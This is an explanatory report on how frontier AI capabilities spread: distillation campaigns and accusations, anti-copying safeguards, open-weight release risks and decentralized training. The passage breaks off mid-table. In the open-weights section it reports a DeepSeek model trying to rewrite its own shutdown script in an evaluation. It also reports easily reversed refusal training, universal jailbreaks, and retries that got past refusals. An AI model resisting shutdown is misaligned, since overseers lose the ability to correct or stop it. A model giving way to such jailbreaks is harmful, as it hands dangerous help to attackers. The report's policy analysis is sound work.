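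A limit on training compute becomes hard to enforce once it falls far enough. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines a regime in which governments ban training above a certain amount of compute and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. As algorithms improve, governments would have to lower the limit and monitor ever smaller clusters. The approach would be hopeless if a single consumer graphics card could one day train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett therefore thinks governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. He considers hidden chips difficult to recover, but continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

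### When could the leaders lose their advantage?

The leaders' advantage lasts only while they can turn more compute into capabilities that matter, and on some tasks they no longer can. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute barely helps and anyone can match the best systems. Pilz and colleagues call this a *performance ceiling*. After the leaders reach it, the access effect continues but the performance effect mostly stops. Strongly diminishing returns would have much the same result. There is no sign yet of a ceiling on general capability, but followers could catch up in particular fields long before they catch up overall.

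The leaders could also run out of money to keep increasing their compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year, from a current annual rate of almost 40 billion dollars. At that pace, it would reach about 2.5 trillion dollars a year in three years. Once the leaders' budgets level off, a follower that can still increase its own will start to close the gap.

An agreement to pause would have a similar effect, because the leaders would stop advancing while the cost of reaching their level kept falling. Pilz and colleagues conclude that a pause probably works only while few developers have access to the dangerous capability, and that a longer pause may need global coordination and strict oversight of compute. But other developers might catch up more slowly than past rates suggest, because much of the measured progress in software may come from training at ever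 larger scale, which a pause would stop.

Even a lasting lead may not help if a weaker model is dangerous enough. In cybersecurity, leaders may be able to use their better models to find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Defense may be harder in biology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Some potentially dangerous tools also don't need much compute. DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations to train, a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold, and similar tools could play a crucial part in developing biological weapons.

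## How much do followers gain by copying the leaders?

Several developers stay within months of the frontier while using a fraction of the leaders' compute. Cheaper computing doesn't fully explain this, because it also helps the leaders, whereas copying mostly helps followers. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that copying cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold. That would shorten the follower's lag by months, but probably wouldn't let it catch up.

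### Copying an idea and copying a model

A follower can reimplement an idea a leader has published, or try to guess one the leader has kept secret. Either way, it writes its own code and pays for its own training run, so it saves only part of the cost of finding out what works.

In distillation, the follower sends the leader's model many questions and tasks, saves the responses, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower doesn't need to know how the leader's model works. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, calls this "a shortcut to more compute" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, because the leader has already paid for the training that makes the responses good. Leading developers also distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

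In its original, narrower sense, distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities that another language model assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal these probabilities, so a rival can train only on the finished text.

The most useful part of a leading model's output to copy is its reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. After training on questions and answers alone, it solved 3 percent of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After training on reasoning written by GPT, Claude or Gemini models, it solved 52 to 55 percent. On the harder MATH benchmark, the reasoning raised its score only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent. Summaries of the reasoning helped less than the full version. Reasoning from all three sources gave similar results on GSM8K,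 so the small model probably gained mostly from seeing problems worked out step by step, which a weaker model might also have provided.

### Could a follower make up a tenfold gap?

Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered three ways a developer with much less compute could keep up with the leaders: innovating faster than them, replicating their innovations, or training on their models' outputs. Only faster innovation could put a follower ahead, and each method narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders.

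Limited resources do push followers to be inventive. DeepSeek, for example, developed a form of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, that needs less compute. But AI developers use most of their compute for experiments, so those with the most compute can test the most ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The transformer and reasoning models both came from companies with plenty of compute, and Epoch AI expects the leaders to keep innovating faster than the followers.

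Followers can sometimes replicate a leader's work quickly. Academics came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Their version, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and may have taken half the compute. But a follower that learned a leader's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing meanwhile. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy finished ideas. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially those that publish their methods.

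Distillation is the most lopsided of these methods. DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller Qwen models by training them on about 800,000 examples. The table gives the results on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH and GPQA (PhD-level science questions). Active parameters are those a model uses for each word it produces.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
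| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model scored 86 percent as high as R1 on MATH but less than half as high on GPQA, where random guessing among the four options would score 25 percent. A small model can learn a narrow skill from a stronger one much more easily than it can learn the stronger model's full range of knowledge.

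The savings in compute varied just as widely. Without distillation, a developer would have needed several times more pre-training compute to reach the same score on GPQA, and roughly hundreds of times more to reach the same score on MATH. Epoch AI therefore looked for evidence from broader sets of tests. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its method, so sixfold is an upper bound on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time.

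Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can let a follower get several times as much out of its compute, which narrows a tenfold gap in compute but doesn't close it. Followers still have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning, and distilled models may do worse in general use than on the benchmarks their developers had in mind.

The leaders' training runs grow about fivefold a year and software efficiency about tenfold, so their effective compute grows about 50-fold a year. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be roughly seven months behind. If distillation made its compute go four times further, it would be roughly three months behind. Under the low estimate of software progress, twofold a year, it would be roughly twelve months behind without distillation and five months behind with it.

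The best Chinese models have recently come out roughly three to five months behind the leaders, and copying could explain why they are so close. But the fourfold saving is only an assumption, and there are other explanations. In *Open models recap* (July 2026), Lambert and Brand suggested that Chinese developers had far more compute than a year earlier, partly from chips abroad, and needed less of it to serve customers.

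### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The campaigns focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

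In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of copying, and in September its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The September counts for each developer cover different periods, so they don't show which one copied most per day.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
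|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | none | no count | |

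These are Anthropic's own figures. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, points out that nobody has independently verified the earlier counts, including the 28.8 million exchanges in the June accusation against Alibaba. The totals also include exchanges that weren't training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and Moonshot saved at least some of the answers for training.

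China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as having no basis in fact or law, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the state-run Global Times published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common throughout the industry. Tian once headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Anthropic accepts that distillation is common but objects to developers doing it covertly and without permission.

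### How much did the copied data contribute?

Lambert thought in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model. He took the campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the two had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. Olmo 3's developers had used about 20 billion for a comparable stage of training. Even so, he doubted that copying was crucial to what these companies had achieved.

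The September figures weaken his point about DeepSeek, which by Anthropic's count held 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as in the whole campaign reported in February. His other doubts are about how models learn, and more data doesn't resolve them. Lambert and Brand argue that distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn from its own attempts. One recent model made tens of millions of attempts in its final run, and using a leader's model to grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow.

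The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert notes that researchers have repeatedly failed to improve on a popular open training set by replacing its old teacher model with a much stronger one. Distillation also isn't enough by itself, or any developer could catch up with Kimi K3 by training on its outputs. Lambert and Brand think that copied examples can help a follower get started in a particular field and gain a few months there.

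Anthropic's own research led it to a different conclusion. It found that distillation can greatly improve a model's coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The model could also get better at biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic didn't say how large these gains were, and it has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but it can run experiments on its models that outsiders can't.

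Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the strongest claim. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies named six companies and said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But some of their details conflict. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek could have used it for later versions of V3, but not for the original R1.

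The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. SCSP is more cautious because benchmark scores can't separate the effect of copying from that of good engineering. By its reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, China's gap with the United States shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by that November. The agencies say the copying began by late 2024, so the gap widened while it was under way.

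Overall, the evidence supports Epoch AI's middle position. Followers would be unlikely to go to this much trouble to copy the leaders if copying didn't help, but nobody has shown that they would be far behind without it.

### What happens when leaders block copying?

Anthropic's newer safeguards against copying provide a partial test. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports Anthropic's October announcement that the safeguards had reduced the data copiers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. The safeguards also required some honest customers to change their software and could wrongly block up to 0.1 percent of requests.

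A month later, unnamed sources told Reuters that these defences were slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, instead. If the safeguards hold, followers should fall further behind in 2027 to the extent that they depended on copying.

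The result will be hard to interpret, though, because a US rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Copiers also have other sources of data. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that stopping them from buying other people's saved conversations with a model is harder than stopping direct campaigns.

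The US government has so far done more about chips than about copying. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had not put any company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for distillation. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

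### Copying and the incentive to cooperate

A leader whose rivals copy its models pays for part of their progress. Suppose it spends $1 billion to reach a new capability, and a follower can come close for $250 million by copying. The follower can charge much less and still make a profit. If a safety agreement requires the leader to spend another $100 million and three months on testing, a follower outside the agreement avoids both the expense and the delay. The leader therefore has less reason to sign unless the agreement also covers the follower or prevents copying. Copying also doesn't give the follower the leader's safety work, since Anthropic reports that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models distilled from it.

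A developer that depends on copying can't determine how fast the frontier advances, and it would slow down if the leaders stopped releasing better models. It can, however, make leading less profitable. In Gan's model, the prize for arriving first causes much of the racing, so a smaller prize might make the leaders less reckless. But a leader whose advantage lasts only a few months has more reason to rush out its next model.

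Leaders can respond by limiting their best models to internal use or selected customers. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the public. But the House Homeland Security Committee reports that by then, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, an American developer had found Z.ai's newest open model, GLM-5.3, comparable to it at building complete cyberattacks. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai had copied cybersecurity skills from the best model of another American company.

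A developer that withholds a model also gives up revenue, and in February Lambert expected that no leading developer would soon stop selling access to its models. Withholding models would make an agreement harder to monitor too, because other developers and governments can't easily judge the capabilities of a model they never see.

### Joint defence by the leading companies

Copying has also prompted the leading companies to cooperate. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the rivals were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts at unauthorised distillation. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but Anthropic had already said in February that it was giving technical evidence to other AI laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. US authorities put the companies' losses from copying at billions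 of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

The companies have good reason to work together against copying, because copiers look for the weakest defence. Z.ai first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model. When the safeguards spoiled the results, its researchers switched to an older Claude model and the other American company's model because they judged both to be less well protected. One company's better defences can therefore push copiers towards its rivals, and a warning from one company helps the others prepare. With only three main leaders, the companies can also easily see who contributes.

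Diffusion helped bring about this small-group cooperation, which fits Olson's theory. But it is much easier for the companies than an agreement to slow down would be. Sharing evidence about copiers takes little effort, protects each company's own revenue, and doesn't require any of them to weaken its position against the other two. The information is also a club good, so outsiders can't free-ride on it.

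The outsiders in this case are Chinese developers, and a wider agreement on pace would need their cooperation. In September, Martindale reported that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

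## What can a single release of open weights undo?

Anyone who downloads open weights gets a finished model, while a follower that copies a leader's model from its outputs has to collect those outputs and train its own. One release can therefore undo the restraint of every other developer that is withholding the same capability. A release does less damage to an agreement on the pace of frontier development, because downloading a model doesn't provide the means to train the next frontier model.

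### What a download contains

Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately, without sending the developer any data, and adapt it to their own tasks. AISI notes that holders pay only for the computing, and the developer can't change or withdraw their copy.

An open-weight release often leaves out the training data and the full code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can't rebuild the model from scratch without these. Users also don't get the researchers who made the model or the chips to train a bigger one. The weights are only part of a good coding agent. Interconnects stresses the tools and software around the model and the simulated environments used to train it, which developers can easily keep private.

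Open weights still help a follower, which can train the model further instead of starting from nothing, and can distil it using the word probabilities that companies selling access keep hidden. But this mostly brings the follower closer to the best open model, which is months behind the frontier.

### Why nobody can recall a release

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, screen requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, ban users, fix weaknesses as attackers find them and, if necessary, withdraw the model. These measures all require control over access, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights, because people can then copy the files, share them and run them unmonitored.

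Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, comes with the weights, but AISI warns that people who have them can often reverse it easily. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken it by accident when they train a model further, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licences are also hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

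Some open models rarely refuse dangerous requests, even before anyone removes their safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but a few more attempts got past the refusals.

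A provider's filters can also hide how a model behaves without them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a Concordia AI evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the filters and 12 percent of the time with them.

Closed models such as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have had weaknesses of this kind too, and The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. But xAI and Google still control these models and can fix them.

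### What openness is good for

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so it can use the model on patient records without sending them to an AI company. It can also rely on the same model for years.

An open-weight model can be much cheaper to use than a closed one. On short hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. Lower prices are good for competition, but they also reduce costs for attackers.

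Evidence on the wider economic benefits is indirect. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models, so they used evidence from related fields, including a 2024 estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national incomes in the long run. The comparison is loose because open-source software comes with the code that others need to rebuild and improve it.

Independent safety research benefits from open weights too, because some of it requires looking inside a model. AISI's Model Transparency team does this kind of work. Outsiders can also test an open model without its provider's filters, which they can't normally do with a closed one.

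Defenders of openness also say it helps people protect themselves. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

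Most of these benefits don't require the newest capabilities. A developer that withheld its most dangerous model could still release others for private use and research, although this would do less to lower the leading developers' prices.

### Sums, best efforts and weakest efforts

The number of developers matters more for some shared goods than for others. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which individual efforts can combine:

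- Sometimes the group gets the *sum* of its members' efforts, as when villagers stock a common woodpile.
- Sometimes only the *best* effort counts, as when several teams look for the same vaccine.
- Sometimes only the *weakest* effort counts. A dyke around an island protects it only up to the height of its lowest stretch.

If three members contribute 2, 5 and 9, the group gets 16 under the first rule, 9 under the second and 2 under the third. If a fourth member joins and contributes 1, the results are 17, 9 and 1. The newcomer makes the group worse off only under the weakest-effort rule.

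Safety research is close to a best-effort good. Once one laboratory has found and published a way to catch a model that deceives its users, a second laboratory adds little by finding it again. Adding developers can't make the best result worse, but each may wait for another to do the research.

Slowing AI development depends on something closer to the sum of developers' efforts. Each developer that slows down reduces the total pace, and a small one that refuses makes little difference. A sum is an imperfect description because the leading developers influence the frontier far more than anyone else.

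Keeping a capability out of circulation depends on whichever developer does the least to restrict it. If nine developers guard their weights and a tenth publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the nine developers' precautions do almost nothing to keep others from getting the capability.

Laboratory experiments at first seem to offer some comfort. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that people would free-ride least when the weakest effort determines the outcome and most when the best effort does, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. When the weakest effort determines the outcome, nobody can shirk and rely on the others to make up for it.

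But that works best when everyone knows how much effort is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, had people contribute towards a threshold without telling them exactly where it was. The uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-effort rule, because the others couldn't compensate for one low contribution. AI developers face a similar uncertainty, since nobody knows exactly how good at hacking or biology a model must be for its release to be catastrophic. Some developers also profit from releasing models, so they may value the shared good less than the others do.

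### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that N developers hold the same dangerous capability, and that each has a chance p of releasing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table uses a p of 5 percent only as an illustration. The last column shows how low each developer's yearly chance would have to be to keep the group's risk the same as with three holders.

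| Holders | At least one release in a year | At least one release in five years | Chance per holder needed for a 14% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 54% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 92% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% | 0.8% |

If the number of developers grew from three to twenty, each would have to be more than six times as careful to keep the total risk the same.

A harmful release can happen even if every developer wants only what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group in which any member can take some action alone. The action's true value is negative if it does more harm than good. Each member estimates this value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic member decides the outcome even when most judge correctly. If the true value is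 −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single developer deciding whether to release a model would wrongly do so about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one developer wrongly releases a model is about 50 percent with four developers and 82 percent with ten.

A developer that understands this can correct for it by acting only when it expects a larger benefit. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold for acting is an estimated value of 0.54 in a group of two and 1 in a group of four. Members can also leave the decision to the group, which an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

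The curse can also prevent good agreements. If a treaty takes effect only once every party has ratified it, any one of them can block it by underestimating its value. A larger field therefore makes a harmful release more likely and a good agreement of this kind less likely.

Unilateral action has often turned out well, however. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who promoted hand-washing against prevailing medical opinion. Bostrom and colleagues concede that more conformity might not have improved history overall. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) adds that institutions usually keep the curse in check. A researcher too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because later trials exist to find its side effects. But Armstrong makes an exception for future AI, which is new and poorly regulated and could cause rare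 but extreme disasters. Open weights fit this exception well, since later tests cannot undo the release of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Are the decisions independent?

The assumption that developers decide independently is doubtful. If ten developers always made the same choice, the yearly risk would be 5 percent rather than 40 percent. Developers see similar test results, and four of the ten near-frontier developers are Chinese companies that answer to one government, which could stop or encourage all four releases.

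The assumption that they are all equally likely to release is just as doubtful, and correcting it raises the estimated risk. Suppose that nine developers would never release and the tenth has a 50 percent chance of doing so. The average is still 5 percent, but the chance of a release is now 50 percent instead of 40. The real field is closer to this example, since Moonshot and DeepSeek release weights as a strategy, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models closed. Adding one developer that releases its weights can therefore raise the risk more than adding several that don't, so the number of developers is not enough to estimate the risk.

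### Why developers release weights

Developers rarely release weights purely for the common good, so teaching them about the curse would probably not stop them. A good open model can bring a new company many users and attention without a sales force. Moonshot and Z.ai also sell popular coding subscriptions for models that anyone can download, because most customers would rather not run a model themselves. Nvidia's motive is that people who build on open models buy its chips.

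Most other companies, though, have no strong financial reason to spend billions of dollars on a model and give it away, according to Interconnects. If investors lose patience, the number of companies releasing near-frontier weights could fall without any agreement.

Many governments also have reason to support open models because they don't want to depend on a few foreign companies for such an important technology. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that this makes bans unworkable, because if the United States prohibited large open models, another state would eventually train and release one. Training a model near the frontier costs relatively little compared with serving it to many customers. This is a strong argument against a ban by one country, but it doesn't rule out a common rule among the few states whose companies can train such models.

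### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

Companies have moved both toward and away from releasing open weights. After the success of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, many companies began to take open models seriously. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Meta had long been the best-known American advocate of openness, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it open-sourced.

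American policy has mostly favoured domestic open-weight models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. However, the testing framework that followed in August left out American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Only closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities would go through the voluntary tests, though open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. This makes sense while open models are well behind closed ones, but it concentrates testing on the models that developers can still fix or withdraw after release. Zhou describes a more restrictive approach to Chinese open models, including bans on government purchases.

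China has moved towards more control without closing its models. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source while keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government hadn't yet decided how to balance the two.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) and required exporters to register in the meantime. According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), the draft would restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters, a limit that Kimi K3 exceeds. But companies that open-source a model would get automatic licences, and the controls exempt technology that is already public. In Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that companies could export such technology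 almost as soon as they reported it.

Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing has thus let open releases continue, but The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that the government is making clear it could stop them.

DeepSeek went further on 3 December with its own risk policy, which sorts each new model into one of three tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the best open model under standard procedures. A model that matches or beats the best open model, but not the leading closed ones, needs extra safeguards, tests without filters and approval from an ethics committee. If a model matches the leading closed ones, DeepSeek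 will release the weights only with documented evidence that the model is safely below the company's "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, says it is unclear whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

A model's tier also depends on what other developers have built. A model in the top tier drops to the middle one once closed models improve, and to the lowest once another developer releases stronger weights. DeepSeek's reasoning is understandable, since withholding a capability that anyone can already download protects almost nobody. But this reasoning allows the least careful developer to lower the standard for DeepSeek.

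## Can decentralized open-source developers be bound by an agreement?

DeepSeek can adopt a release policy because it is a company, with managers who can set the policy and a government that can enforce it. Many other people who work on open models have no organisation that could sign an agreement. An agreement can still constrain most of them indirectly, through the states they live in and the firms whose models and computers they use. It could not control models that are already public, but so far nobody without wealthy backers has trained a new one close to the frontier.

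### Who could make a promise, and who could break it?

Open-source developers range from large companies to individuals working alone.

| Developer | Who can consent | What inspectors can check | Whom a state can punish | Does a promise bind someone who copies the project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that publishes weights | Its management | Its data centres and unreleased models | The company and its managers | No, but the company's own future models stay covered |
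| Foundation or research collective | Its board or host institution | Its code, data and chips | The institution | No |
| People who modify published models | Nobody on behalf of the rest | What they upload or run on rented chips | Individuals, one at a time | No |
| Network that trains across many owners' machines | Perhaps its founders or coordinator | The coordinating software and larger participants | Founders and participants it can identify | No |

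Marin, which began at Stanford University, is a research collective that publishes its code, data and experiments as it works. In August 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion parameters. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the chips, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned compute at 2.7 × 10^24 operations, almost half of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5.

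Marin already publishes nearly everything inspectors could ask for, and both Stanford and its donor have some leverage over it. But anyone else with about 800 such chips could use the public code to start a similar run without having agreed to anything.

Nobody could negotiate on behalf of everyone who modifies published models. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, and that GitHub, a website for sharing code, had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024. If one person promises not to remove a model's safeguards, someone else can still download the same weights and do it.

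### How training over the internet works

A training run spread across several sites may still have a single owner. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a run across their own data centres from communities that train over the internet with no central point of control. A company might split a run between sites to get enough electricity, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches such a run across a dozen sites. The company still controls the run and can sign an agreement that covers it.

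Connecting many owners' machines is harder. In a data centre, each chip processes some of the training data and works out how the model's weights should change. The chips then combine their results and continue from the same updated weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that they do this several times a second, which is far too often for an ordinary internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that, for a model like DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, one exchange of updates would take about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take roughly 5,000 years.

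Developers therefore make the exchanges both rarer and smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters in repeated rounds:

1. Each participant starts with the same full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
2. The participant's software finds how the weights have changed and uploads only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096. It saves the rest and adds them to the next round's changes.
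3. A program called a validator tests the uploads on small samples of data, rejects any that look poor or copied, and selects up to 20.
4. Every participant downloads the selected changes and applies their average, so that all the copies match again.

Each uploaded change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. Uploading 64 changes from a block of 4,096 takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 for the whole block, a 146-fold reduction. Since participants also exchange changes only once every 30 steps, total traffic falls more than 4,000-fold. Each exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips spent 94.5 percent of their time training.

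Unreliable machines caused less trouble than slow connections. About 24 participants were active at a time, so others could take over when one dropped out. At least 70 took part over the whole run.

But this method requires every participant to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that these cost about $50 an hour to rent, so "almost no one can join". Adding participants also makes training less efficient. Going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result.

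The alternative is to split the model itself. Cruz's team divided a model with 100 billion parameters into 16 consecutive parts and put each on one older chip, which rents for $1.25 an hour. Each machine passes its intermediate results to the next. Compression cut each transfer from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes, and training ran about 65 percent as fast as it would have with all the chips in one place. But these chips were in professional data centres, five of them in the United States, and the team hasn't yet opened such a run to strangers or home computers.

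Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better, because much of the work is generating attempts at problems, and a machine can do that with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI reports that the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B, a model Alibaba had already published.

### The largest runs so far

The table compares network runs with three conventional ones. The compute figures for the network runs use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per training token.

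| Run | Trained over the internet? | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
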